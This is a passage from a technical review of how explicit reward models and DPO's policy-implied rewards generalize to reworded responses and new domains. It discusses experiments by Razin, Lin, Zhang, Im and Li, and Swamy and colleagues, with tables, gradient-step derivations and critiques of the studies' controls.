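Razin and colleagues used six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each one on either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to mathematics problems. They tested every reward on the same seven sets of 200 pairs. The table gives the mean accuracy over the six models and three random seeds.

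| Test set | UltraFeedback training, explicit | UltraFeedback training, implied | RewardMATH training, explicit | RewardMATH training, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
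| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward led the policy-implied reward by 10.6 points in distribution. It also led under token-level shift, averaging 66.5% across the three reworded test sets, compared with 60.2% for the policy-implied reward. Under domain shift, the policy-implied reward led, averaging 72.0% compared with 62.1% for the explicit reward.

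The explicit reward was more accurate than the policy-implied reward on reworded responses, mainly because it had already been more accurate on the originals. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both rewards by between 6 and 7 points. Translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by about 10 points and the policy-implied reward's by about 3. Razin and colleagues conclude that policy-implied rewards are less robust to token-level shifts, which is true if robustness means accuracy after the shift, but not if it means how little accuracy is lost.

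Their explanation is that the ordinary test set is close to a token-level shift, since new responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use other words. This is plausible and fits their theory that the policy-implied reward depends heavily on individual tokens. But it makes the theory harder to test, because any advantage the explicit reward has on in-distribution data then counts as support.

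Training on RewardMATH gives clearer evidence. Both rewards reached 97% accuracy in distribution. On RewardBench's mathematics problems, which Razin and colleagues class as a token-level shift from RewardMATH, the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the policy-implied reward 51.5%, barely better than guessing. The test pairs come from a different collection, so more than the wording may have changed, but a 47-point gap is hard to dismiss when both rewards did equally well in distribution.

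Under domain shift, the two rewards trained on RewardMATH average 50.5% and 51.7%, but the gap between them varies by domain. Neither could rank chat responses at all, while the policy-implied reward led by 13.6 points on code. Code was the only domain where it led after training on either RewardMATH or UltraFeedback. After UltraFeedback training, it also led on RewardBench's mathematics but tied on RewardMATH.

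Small differences in the table mean little because, with 200 test pairs, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 3.4 points from the choice of pairs alone. Repeating the training with new random seeds does not reduce this error.

Razin and colleagues also tested a judge model, whose reward is the probability it gives to answering "Yes" when asked whether a response is correct. After UltraFeedback training, it scored 71.4% in distribution, 66.6% under token-level shift and 61.6% under domain shift, much like the explicit reward. After RewardMATH training, it scored 91.8% on RewardBench's mathematics. A reward based on a token probability can therefore still handle new wording well. The policy-implied reward instead depends on the probabilities of the response's own tokens.

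### Choosing among several candidates

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran an experiment in which they knew the true preference probabilities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on HH-RLHF, treated its scores as the true rewards and used the Bradley–Terry model to relabel the pairs. They then trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the relabelled data, both starting from the same Pythia model with 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters.

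On validation pairs, the explicit reward's predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones than the policy-implied reward's were. Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2 to 16 responses to each test prompt and had each reward pick the best and the worst, which is closer to how developers use rewards than judging a fixed set of pairs. The explicit reward picked more accurately at every number of responses.

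The comparison is not fully controlled. The main text describes the same learning rate and batch size for all experiments, but the appendix gives the explicit reward ten times DPO's learning rate and twice its batch size. DPO made only about 73 updates, in one pass through about 4,700 training prompts with a batch size of 64, so some of its deficit may come from too little training.

The result on probabilities is further complicated because the paper defines the policy-implied probability once with $\beta$ and once without it. Leaving out $\beta$ does not affect which candidate wins, but at the paper's setting of $\beta=0.05$ it makes every reward difference 20 times larger and the predicted probabilities far too extreme. The candidate test is therefore more reliable than the probability test.

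In another experiment, the policy was trained on both the original labels and the explicit reward model's predicted probabilities. The resulting policy-implied reward ranked pairs more accurately than the one from ordinary DPO. A log ratio can therefore express a better reward than DPO found from the labels alone, so the log-ratio form is not the only limit on the reward's accuracy.

### Why the two large comparisons disagree

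Lin and colleagues found no overall gap in distribution, while Razin and colleagues found a large one on UltraFeedback. Their setups differ in several ways:

| | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback training pairs | About 100,000 or more | 2,000 |
| Epochs | 1 explicit, 2 implied | 5 for both |
| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-6}$ explicit, $10^{-6}$ implied | $10^{-6}$ for both |
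| $\beta$ | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Choice of settings | Best validation accuracy for each reward | Same settings, similar fit to the training data |
| Main shifts tested | Other chat, question-answering and summary datasets | New wording, or mathematics and code |

The studies disagree partly because they average over different datasets. On UltraFeedback, the only training set they share, Lin and colleagues also found the explicit reward ahead, though by an average of 1.7 points rather than 10.6. They found a tie overall because the policy-implied reward did slightly better on Arena and HH-RLHF.

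Much of the remaining difference probably comes from repeated training on a small dataset. Razin and colleagues trained on the same 2,000 pairs five times, until both rewards ranked more than 99% of them correctly. Lin and colleagues trained once or twice on at least fifty times as many pairs.

Training repeatedly on the same data encourages memorization, and DPO may be more prone to it than an explicit reward model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly labelling HH-RLHF training pairs. Over three epochs, DPO's loss on these pairs fell almost to zero, while its loss on correctly labelled validation pairs rose. The explicit reward model's losses on both sets stayed close to what guessing would give.

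This doesn't prove that memorization caused the gap on UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues' explicit rewards fitted their training pairs as closely as the policy-implied rewards did, although with real labels they could do so partly by learning something that generalizes.

The value of $\beta$ seems less important. In Lin and colleagues' tuning runs with Gemma-7B, raising $\beta$ from 0.03 to 0.1 never changed validation accuracy by more than 1.3 points. Razin and colleagues tried lower and higher values of both $\beta$ and the learning rate on Llama-3.1-8B and got the same pattern of results.

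Still, the policy has to change a great deal to fit the labels when $\beta$ is small. Razin and colleagues report a training loss below 0.04 on UltraFeedback, which requires an average reward lead of at least 3.2. At $\beta=0.01$, the log probability of the chosen response must have risen by at least 320 on average relative to the rejected one. At $\beta=0.03$, the same lead would require a rise of only 107.

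Lin and colleagues gave each reward the settings that suited it best, as a developer would. Razin and colleagues held the settings fixed and checked that both rewards fitted the training data about equally well, which brought them closer to isolating the effect of how each reward computes its score.

The two papers disagree about domain shift partly because they define it differently. Lin and colleagues' main experiments moved between collections of mostly conversational English text, so they could not show an advantage on mathematics or code. But Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma-2B on RewardBench, whose reasoning category combines the mathematics and code subsets that Razin and colleagues used. The table compares the results, using a simple average of mathematics and code for Razin and colleagues' six models.

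| Training data | Explicit | Policy-implied |
|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues, UltraFeedback (2,000 pairs) | 63% | 78% |
| Lin and colleagues, Arena (22,000 pairs) | 62% | 74% |
| Lin and colleagues, HH-RLHF (115,000 pairs) | 70% | 65% |
| Lin and colleagues, UltraFeedback (about 100,000 pairs or more) | 83% | 72% |

The studies reached opposite results, although they trained on samples of the same dataset and used nearly the same test. Most of the change came from the explicit reward, which rose from 63% to 83%, while the policy-implied reward fell from 78% to 72%.

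The explicit reward also generally did better when trained on larger datasets, possibly because its new scoring layer needs many chat pairs before it can score reasoning well, while the policy-implied reward's unembedding matrix is already pretrained. This is only a guess, because the datasets differ in content as well as size, and UltraFeedback draws on a broad range of instructions. Training the same models on increasing amounts of UltraFeedback would test it directly.

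Which reward does better therefore depends on the kind of shift. Explicit rewards did better on new wording and in most transfers between chat datasets. Policy-implied rewards often did better on code and sometimes on mathematics, at least when the explicit reward had little training data.

### Benchmarks of released models

*RewardBench* (2024), the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models, found that DPO models failed to generalize to popular preference test sets and that their performance varied more than that of explicit reward models. Its leaderboard helped establish the view that policy-implied rewards generalize poorly. However, Lin and colleagues point out that such benchmarks don't control the training data, so the difference could come from the data rather than from how the models compute a reward.

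*RMGAP* provides a closer comparison. It tests whether a reward adapts to the style a prompt asks for. Each test item has four responses in different styles, along with prompts that each fit one response best. For example, one prompt calls for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and another for a casual explanation for teenagers. An explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 family ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for a DPO model with the same backbone. The explicit model scored higher in all four domains.

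A reward that ignored the prompt would get exactly half of these pairs right, because the same two responses are compared under two prompts and the better one under the first is the worse one under the second. The DPO model scored only about 5 points above that. Both models were existing releases that weren't trained for this comparison, so differences in their training data may explain part of the gap between them.

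*RM-Bench* (2024) found the opposite, that DPO models did better than explicit reward models trained on the same preference dataset. All the models came from the Tülu 2.5 series, and the DPO models used a 13-billion-parameter reference model. The DPO models were still not very accurate, with average accuracies from 57.5% to 62.1% across four datasets.

The benchmark paper suggests that the reference model is responsible, because the policy-implied reward subtracts that model's log probability. There is some reason to doubt this, because when Razin and colleagues trained a policy-implied reward without a reference model, it showed much the same strengths and weaknesses as the standard version.

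The choice of test may also explain the result. *RM-Bench* measures whether a reward is sensitive to small differences in content and robust to changes in style. Policy-implied rewards would be expected to do well on it if they relied less on misleading cues. That would fit Li, Kumar and Pathak's results on shortcuts, although their explanation does not carry over to DPO's loss. However, results from a single model family are only weak evidence for this possibility.

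### Reward margins

Ranking accuracy ignores how far apart a pair's two rewards are, so Razin and colleagues also measured the absolute difference between them, called the absolute reward margin. They divided this margin by the standard deviation of all the rewards on the test set, so that a reward on a larger scale would not automatically have larger margins.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Policy-implied |
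|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In distribution | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | In distribution | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The explicit reward had the wider average margin in all six rows, including the domain shifts where it was less accurate. Razin and colleagues connect this to their earlier proofs that low reward variance flattens the reinforcement learning objective and slows the policy's progress. Margins are related to variance because the expected squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled responses is twice the variance.

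A wide margin helps only if the reward ranks the responses correctly, and the absolute margin doesn't show which response scored higher. After UltraFeedback training, the explicit reward's average margin on RewardBench's mathematics was 1.09, slightly wider than the policy-implied reward's 1.06. But the explicit reward's accuracy there was 51.3%, so it scored the wrong answer higher about half the time.

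Dividing by the overall standard deviation also makes the margin depend on differences between prompts, which have no effect on ranking. Suppose two prompts each have one response with reward 1 and one with reward 0. The standard deviation is 0.5 and the normalized margin is 2. Adding 10 to both rewards for the second prompt leaves every comparison unchanged but raises the standard deviation to about 5 and cuts the normalized margin to 0.2. Since the Bradley–Terry loss does not depend on these differences, the explicit reward's wider margins could partly reflect more uniform rewards across prompts, rather than a clearer separation between good and bad answers to the same prompt.

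## Why do policy-implied rewards depend on exact wording?

Razin and colleagues explain the poor results on reworded responses by analyzing how a single training step changes the rewards of responses outside the training set. A step that raises the explicit reward of one response also raises it for responses with similar hidden representations. When the reward is policy-implied, the increase mainly extends to responses that share tokens with the training response, and the step can lower the reward of a response that means the same thing in different words.

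### The effect of one training step

Suppose training takes one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on the pair $(x,y^+,y^-)$. For either reward, the reward of an unseen response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta\,g\,\big\langle\nabla r(\bar x,\bar y),\;\nabla r(x,y^+)-\nabla r(x,y^-)\big\rangle,\qquad g=\sigma\big(r(x,y^-)-r(x,y^+)\big)$$

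Here $\nabla r$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the trainable parameters, and $g$ is the weight that the Bradley–Terry loss gives the pair. The unseen response gains reward if its gradient is more similar to the chosen response's gradient than to the rejected one's.

Razin and colleagues simplify the problem by holding the hidden representations fixed, so that training changes only the vector $u$ in the explicit reward model and the unembedding matrix $U$ in the policy. They consider this reasonable because reward models with a frozen network have performed competitively.

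The gradient of the explicit reward is then just the hidden representation $h_{x,y}$ of the prompt and complete response, which gives

$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle$$

The words of the response affect this change only through its representation. If the network represents two phrasings alike, their rewards move together.

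The gradient of the policy-implied reward is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\nabla r_{\text{implied}}(x,y)=\beta\sum_k\big(e_{y_k}-\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)\,h_{x,y_{<k}}^\top$$

The vector $e_{y_k}$ has a 1 for the token actually written at position $k$ and 0 for every other token. Taking the inner product of two such gradients produces one term for every pairing of a position $k$ in the unseen response with a position $l$ in a training response:

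$$\Delta r_{\text{implied}}(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta\,g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y^+)\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y^+_{<l}}\big\rangle-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y^-)\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y^-_{<l}}\big\rangle\Big]$$

Similarity between representations still matters, but each similarity now has a coefficient in front that depends on the tokens. For a training response $v$, it is

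$$\rho_{k,l}(v)=\mathbb 1[\bar y_k=v_l]-\pi_\theta(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<l})-\pi_\theta(v_l\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\big\langle\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k}),\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,v_{<l})\big\rangle$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. When they match, the coefficient is positive, and similarity to the chosen response raises the reward, as it does for an explicit reward. When they differ, the coefficient can be negative, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place. A negative coefficient means that similarity to the chosen response lowers the reward.

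### A one-token example

Suppose we ask the model whether it agrees with a statement, and training takes one step on a pair with "Yes" as the chosen response and "No" as the rejected one. The vocabulary has four tokens, and we set $\eta=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $g=0.5$. The prompt's representation $h_x$ is $(0,2)$, and the explicit reward starts with $u=(0,0)$. All these numbers are invented to keep the example simple.

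| | Yes | No | Sure | Nope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation after the response, $h_{x,y}$ | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0.8, 0.3) | (−0.7, 0.4) |
| Explicit reward after the step | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Change in the token's row of $U$ | (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Probability before the step | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability after the step | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
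| Policy-implied reward after the step | 0.30 | −0.70 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The explicit reward adds half the difference between the "Yes" and "No" representations to $u$, giving $(1,0)$. "Sure" has a representation close to that of "Yes", so its reward rises too, and the reward of "Nope" falls.

Training the policy-implied reward changes only the rows for "Yes" and "No". "Sure" and "Nope" both lose a third of their probability, because "Yes" becomes more likely and the probabilities must sum to one. Their rewards fall by the same amount, so the policy-implied reward ranks them equally. More training on "Yes" and "No", on any prompts, would not change this, because the rows for "Sure" and "Nope" would still receive no gradient.

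The policy uses $h_x$, the representation before the answer, and depends on the answer only through its row of $U$. The explicit reward uses the representation after the network has processed the answer, which can encode that "Sure" and "Yes" mean nearly the same thing.

Pairs with only one new token are less of a problem. The policy-implied reward correctly ranks "Yes" above "Nope" and "Sure" above "No" because one row in each pair has moved.

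### What the theorem proves

Razin and colleagues generalize this example in their Theorem 2. It has three main assumptions:

- Hidden representations stay fixed during training.
- Every training response is a single token.
- Both rewards can rank all the training pairs correctly.

With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent then drives the training loss of both rewards to zero. But on any test set of single tokens that never appeared as training responses, the policy-implied reward has an accuracy of exactly 50% throughout training. This is true regardless of the starting matrix $U$ or how well the representations capture meaning.

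The explicit reward's accuracy depends on the representations. Let $u^*$ be the shortest vector that ranks every training pair correctly by a margin of at least 1:

$$u^*=\arg\min_u\|u\|^2\quad\text{such that}\quad\langle u,h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-}\rangle\ge1\ \text{for every training pair}$$

After enough training, the explicit reward correctly ranks every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly. In the example, $u^*$ is $(0.5,0)$, which scores "Sure" 0.75 higher than "Nope". If the network represented "Sure" as $(-0.8,0.3)$ instead, both $u^*$ and the trained reward would rank it below "Nope". So the theorem proves that the policy-implied reward fails in this setting and that the explicit reward can succeed, but not that the explicit reward always will.

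The 50% comes entirely from ties, so the theorem doesn't explain how a policy-implied reward could do worse than guessing.

### How longer responses can fall below chance

In the one-token example, "Sure" and "Nope" belong to the same probability distribution, so raising the probability of "Yes" lowers theirs equally. In longer responses, the last words of agreeing and disagreeing answers usually follow different openings, so their probabilities come from different distributions.

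Suppose the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and one other word 0.1 after an agreeing opening. After a disagreeing opening, it gives "no" 0.5, "nope" 0.4 and another word 0.1. Training uses "yes" in the chosen response and "no" in the rejected one. The unseen responses have different openings from those in training, but their openings lead to the same probabilities and similar representations.

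For an unseen response that also ends in "yes", the coefficient for the final words is $1-0.5-0.5+0.42=0.42$, where 0.42 is the inner product of the two distributions. For one that ends in "certainly", it is $0-0.4-0.5+0.42=-0.48$. The coefficients for "no" and "nope" have the same values but enter with the opposite sign because they come from the rejected response.

| Last word of unseen response | Coefficient | Effect on its reward |
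|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.42 | Rises |
| certainly | −0.48 | Falls |
| no | 0.42 | Falls |
| nope | −0.48 | Rises |

Making "yes" more likely lowers the probability of "certainly", and making "no" less likely raises the probability of "nope". So the policy-implied reward ranks the original words correctly but reverses the order of their synonyms. This calculation covers only the final words and omits the small terms that compare an agreeing context with a disagreeing one.

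### The Persona experiment

Razin and colleagues tested this on Persona, a dataset of statements that a person with a given trait might agree or disagree with. They used 80 statements about agreeableness for training and 40 for testing. For every statement, the chosen response expressed agreement and the rejected one expressed disagreement. They wrote four responses of each kind, such as "In my view, the answer is yes" and "My judgement: no". They also wrote paraphrases for testing, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

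They trained both rewards on four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, updating the whole network. The table gives the mean accuracy over the models and three random seeds.

| Responses | Statements | Explicit | Policy-implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The policy-implied reward ranked almost all of the paraphrases backwards, even for statements it had trained on. Higher and lower learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

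The explicit reward's success also fits the theory. Razin and colleagues computed $u^*$ from the original responses, using the models' representations before training. $u^*$ ranked every paraphrased pair correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the others.

However, the choice of paraphrases may explain much of the near-zero accuracy. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected training responses but none of the chosen ones. Training therefore makes "My" less likely as an opening, which lowers the reward of the agreeing paraphrases. The disagreeing paraphrases begin with "I", which opens none of the training responses, although it appears later in two of the rejected ones.

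This effect still depends on exact wording, but it comes from sharing a word with the rejected responses rather than from competing with the chosen ones. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Testing paraphrases whose opening words appear nowhere in the training responses would show how much of the reversal remains.

The task was also very easy for a reward that recognizes agreement, because every chosen response agreed with its statement and the reward could ignore the statement. The experiment is good evidence that a policy-implied reward can fit its training pairs perfectly without learning what they have in common. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens with ordinary preference data, where new responses share many words with old ones.

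### Two other possible causes

The two rewards also differ in ways unrelated to matching tokens. The explicit reward uses only the representation at the end of the response, while the policy-implied reward uses one from every position. Representations from the middle of a response don't capture its full meaning, so they could make the policy-implied reward less accurate. The policy-implied reward also subtracts the reference model's log probability, which might introduce further errors.

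Razin and colleagues tested both possibilities with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback. In one variant, they applied the explicit reward's vector $u$ to the average representation over all positions in the response. In another, they dropped the reference model from the policy-implied reward and used $\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ alone. Each variant showed much the same pattern as the original.

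These results make both explanations unlikely for the gap on UltraFeedback, but the tests used one model and one training set. Razin and colleagues also note that intermediate representations could still matter when the last token changes the meaning of the whole response.

Judge models also use token probabilities as rewards, but they ranked the Persona paraphrases perfectly. A judge reads the whole response before it produces the token "Yes". Because that token is the same for every response, wording affects the reward mainly through the judge's internal representation of the response.

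### Why new prompts can be easier than new words

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the same kind of reward. They prove that DPO can generalize to new prompts with high accuracy if the responses stay the same. They also hold representations fixed and mostly consider one-token responses.

In their formula, the effect of a training pair on a test pair is proportional to the product of two factors. One is the similarity between the two prompts' representations. The other, which they call preference sharing, depends on the response tokens:

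$$\big\langle e_{\bar y^+}-e_{\bar y^-},\;e_{y^+}-e_{y^-}\big\rangle$$

For a training pair that prefers "Yes" to "No", it has the following values:

| Test pair | Preference sharing |
|---|---|
| Yes over No | 2 |
| Yes over Nope | 1 |
| Sure over Nope | 0 |
| No over Yes | −2 |

The zero for "Sure over Nope" is the failure that Razin and colleagues prove. The two papers therefore describe the same mechanism but test different things.

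The negative value can be useful. Suppose a policy should answer "Yes" to cautious statements and "No" to reckless ones. If the representations of the two kinds of statement point in nearly opposite directions, their similarity is negative, and multiplying it by −2 gives a positive number. Training on cautious statements then also teaches the policy to reject reckless ones.

Im and Li's model has $K$ values, such as risk aversion, each with one cluster of statements that fit the value and one of statements that oppose it. With $Q$ training examples per cluster, they bound the share of new examples that the reward ranks wrongly by

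$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$$

The bound falls below 5% at about 880 examples per cluster for 10 values and about 995 for 100 values, so the number of examples needed per cluster grows only slowly with the number of values.

These figures rely on a bound that holds only with a certain probability. For 10 values, the theorem's lower limit on that probability is below zero until each cluster has at least about 160,000 examples. The theory describes how the need for data grows, but it doesn't guarantee anything for datasets of ordinary size.

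Im and Li's experiments broadly support this account. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on statements covering 1 to 16 personality traits, updating either the last layer alone or the whole network. In both cases, reward margins on new statements grew much as they did on training statements, and more slowly when there were more traits. They tested only data from the training distribution.

A policy-implied reward should therefore do well when the same few answers recur, as with yes-or-no questions. Razin and colleagues consider unseen responses the more realistic case, and they are right about open-ended chat. Most preference data fall between these two cases, because long responses are almost always new as a whole but consist mostly of familiar tokens.

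### When the representations also change

The "Sure" and "Nope" result is exact when the representations are fixed, but developers normally train the whole network. Razin and colleagues note that this adds terms to the change in reward. They leave these terms out because they depend on the network's architecture and are harder to interpret.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), an earlier paper by Razin and other colleagues, shows what such a term can do. It treats each hidden representation as a set of parameters that training can adjust directly, along with $U$. For a single training pair with one-token responses, the log probability of any other token $z$ then changes at a rate proportional to

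$$\langle U_z,\;U_{y^+}-U_{y^-}\rangle$$

plus an amount that is the same for all such tokens. Here $U_z$ is the row of $U$ for token $z$.

This breaks the tie between "Sure" and "Nope". With the step size from the earlier example, training adds $0.25\,(U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}})$ to the prompt's representation. Suppose the difference $U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}}$ has an inner product of 0.6 with the row for "Sure" and −0.4 with the row for "Nope". Before the softmax, the score of "Sure" then rises by 0.15 and the score of "Nope" falls by 0.10, so the policy-implied reward for "Sure" ends up 0.125 higher than the one for "Nope". The rows often encode meaning, so this term can help a policy-implied reward generalize to new words.

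Training can also raise the probability of tokens that mean the opposite of the chosen one. *Unintentional Unalignment* trained Llama-3-8B on one Persona prompt at a time, updating the whole network. When the chosen token was "Yes" and the rejected one "No", the tokens that gained probability included other forms of "yes", such as the lower-case one. When the chosen token was "Sure" and the rejected one "Yes", "sure" gained probability, but so did "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Subtracting the unembedding row for "Yes" from the row for "Sure" removes much of the meaning they share, and what remains can point towards disagreement.

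So the 50% in the theorem doesn't apply exactly to fully trained models, which can do better or worse on new words. Razin and colleagues argue that the extra terms don't cancel the dependence on tokens, because their experiments trained the whole network and still matched their predictions. This is convincing for the responses they tested, but the gains for other forms of "yes" suggest that the extra terms can sometimes outweigh the dependence on tokens.

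### Translations and new domains

On UltraFeedback, translation reduced the policy-implied reward's accuracy less than paraphrasing did, even though a translation into French changes nearly every word. The reward's dependence on tokens therefore isn't only a matter of how many tokens match.

The coefficients may explain the difference between the two drops. An English synonym is often a likely alternative to the word in the training response, which makes the coefficient negative. A French word is very unlikely in an English sentence, and the English word is unlikely in a French one, so the coefficient is close to zero. By this reasoning, paraphrases can reverse a ranking, but translations mostly weaken it. Nobody has tested this explanation, and with 200 test pairs the difference could partly be chance.

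The paraphrases seem valid. Razin and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to keep the meaning but reuse as few words as possible. They checked 40 of the 400 paraphrases by hand and found one invalid. GPT-5 mini checked all 400 and flagged 9 as possibly invalid.

The theory makes a weaker prediction about domain shifts. An explicit reward generalizes when the direction that separates good from bad responses in training also separates them at test time. Paraphrases should leave that direction mostly intact. But the direction that separates a helpful chat answer from an unhelpful one may be nearly unrelated to whether a proof is valid or a program runs. In that case, explicit rewards lose their advantage, which fits their weaker results on mathematics and code.

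This doesn't explain why policy-implied rewards sometimes did clearly better there, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. For code, one possible reason is that the two programs in a pair may be almost identical. Both rewards had their smallest margins on code, which is consistent with this. If two programs begin with the same tokens, those tokens add the same amount to both policy-implied rewards, so the comparison depends only on the tokens from the first difference onward. An explicit reward is computed from a single summary of each program, so the difference has to show up in that summary. This explanation doesn't fit RewardBench's mathematics, where the policy-implied reward also did much better after training on UltraFeedback but margins were wide.

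### How the mechanism relates to classical theory

With fixed representations and one-token responses, both rewards are logistic regressions. They differ only in their input features, which for a preference pair are

$$\phi_{\text{explicit}}=h_{x,y^+}-h_{x,y^-},\qquad\phi_{\text{implied}}=\beta\,(e_{y^+}-e_{y^-})\,h_x^\top$$

The explicit reward has one set of weights for all responses. The policy-implied reward has a separate set for every token in the vocabulary, and each pair involves only two of those sets. Ng and Jordan's theorems don't cover this difference, because both classifiers in them use the same features.

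In the one-token example, the dependence on wording comes from how the reward computes its score, not from whether its training is generative or discriminative. DPO's generative counterpart is the log ratio of a language model fitted to "Yes" and one fitted to "No". If both models start from the reference model, one training step lowers the row for "Sure" equally in both, and the same is true of "Nope", so their log ratios are still tied. Discriminant analysis is also generative, but it would rank "Sure" above "Nope" if applied to the representations after the response.

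The dependence on wording also comes from gradient descent. Many matrices $U$ fit the training pair perfectly, including some that raise "Sure" along with "Yes". The training loss doesn't depend on the row for "Sure", so it is the same for all of these matrices, and gradient descent leaves that row at its initial value. Theorems about which objective has the better optimum don't determine which of these matrices training will reach.

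The theory of covariate shift comes closer to predicting the failure, because it covers parameters that the training inputs don't determine, such as the separate weights of "winner" and "prize" in the spam filter. The training pairs contain no information about the rows of $U$ for "Sure" and "Nope". An explicit reward model may also have to score new representations that its training pairs contain little information about, but a new word doesn't automatically produce one.

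## Does having to generate answers make the reward harder to learn?

A task has a generation–verification gap when good answers are easier to recognize than to produce. A Sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check but may take an hour to solve. Such gaps suggest another reason why policy-implied rewards might be weak. An explicit reward model only has to recognize good answers. The model behind a policy-implied reward also has to produce them, so it may need more data to learn the same preferences.

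Swamy and colleagues make the most detailed case for this idea, mainly to explain why two-stage RLHF produces better policies than DPO. Razin and colleagues argue that the idea doesn't explain ranking accuracy.

### Why a separate reward model should not help

In two-stage RLHF, human preferences reach the policy only through the reward model, which can lose information about them but can't add any. The policy's samples don't add human judgements either, because the reward model labels them.

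Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorem makes this precise. Its simplest version has no reference model and sets $\beta=1$, so a policy's implied reward is just $\ln\pi(y\mid x)$. The proof has three steps:

1. If the explicit reward models and the policies cover the same reward functions, both methods find the same best reward $\hat r$, since they minimize the same loss.
2. As in DPO's derivation, reinforcement learning on $\hat r$ finds the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution proportional to $e^{\hat r(x,y)}$.
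3. Since $\hat r$ is also the implied reward of some policy $\hat\pi$, that distribution is $\hat\pi$ itself. Reinforcement learning therefore returns the policy that direct training had already found.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO's derivation also assumes that the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The policy in the Canberra example violates this condition, yet its implied reward ranks the pair correctly. So the condition seems to matter for what the policy generates but not for how its implied reward ranks answers.

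### The gap in practice

Swamy and colleagues tested the theorem on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They first trained each model on human-written summaries. From each resulting model, they trained a DPO policy and an explicit reward model on the same roughly 93,000 preference pairs.

They then used the explicit reward model for one round of iterative DPO. The policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. All the policies were trained with DPO's loss and the same settings, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a policy's summary to a human-written one.

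| Policy | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on human preferences | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on human preferences, two epochs | 52.2% | not reported |
| Iterative round from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Iterative round from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same number of training steps, the iterative round beat ordinary DPO by about 6 percentage points at both model sizes. Each win rate comes from 600 posts and has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap between the last two results for the larger model is weak evidence of a real difference.

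### Other explanations for the gap

Swamy and colleagues consider several other explanations, including that DPO controls drift from the reference model less well because it never samples from the policy. They accept that this contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation because both methods in their experiment used the same form of regularization.

Another possible explanation is that extra samples make optimization easier even if they contain no new information, as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier. In a test of this explanation, nearly tripling the number of posts in the iterative round raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

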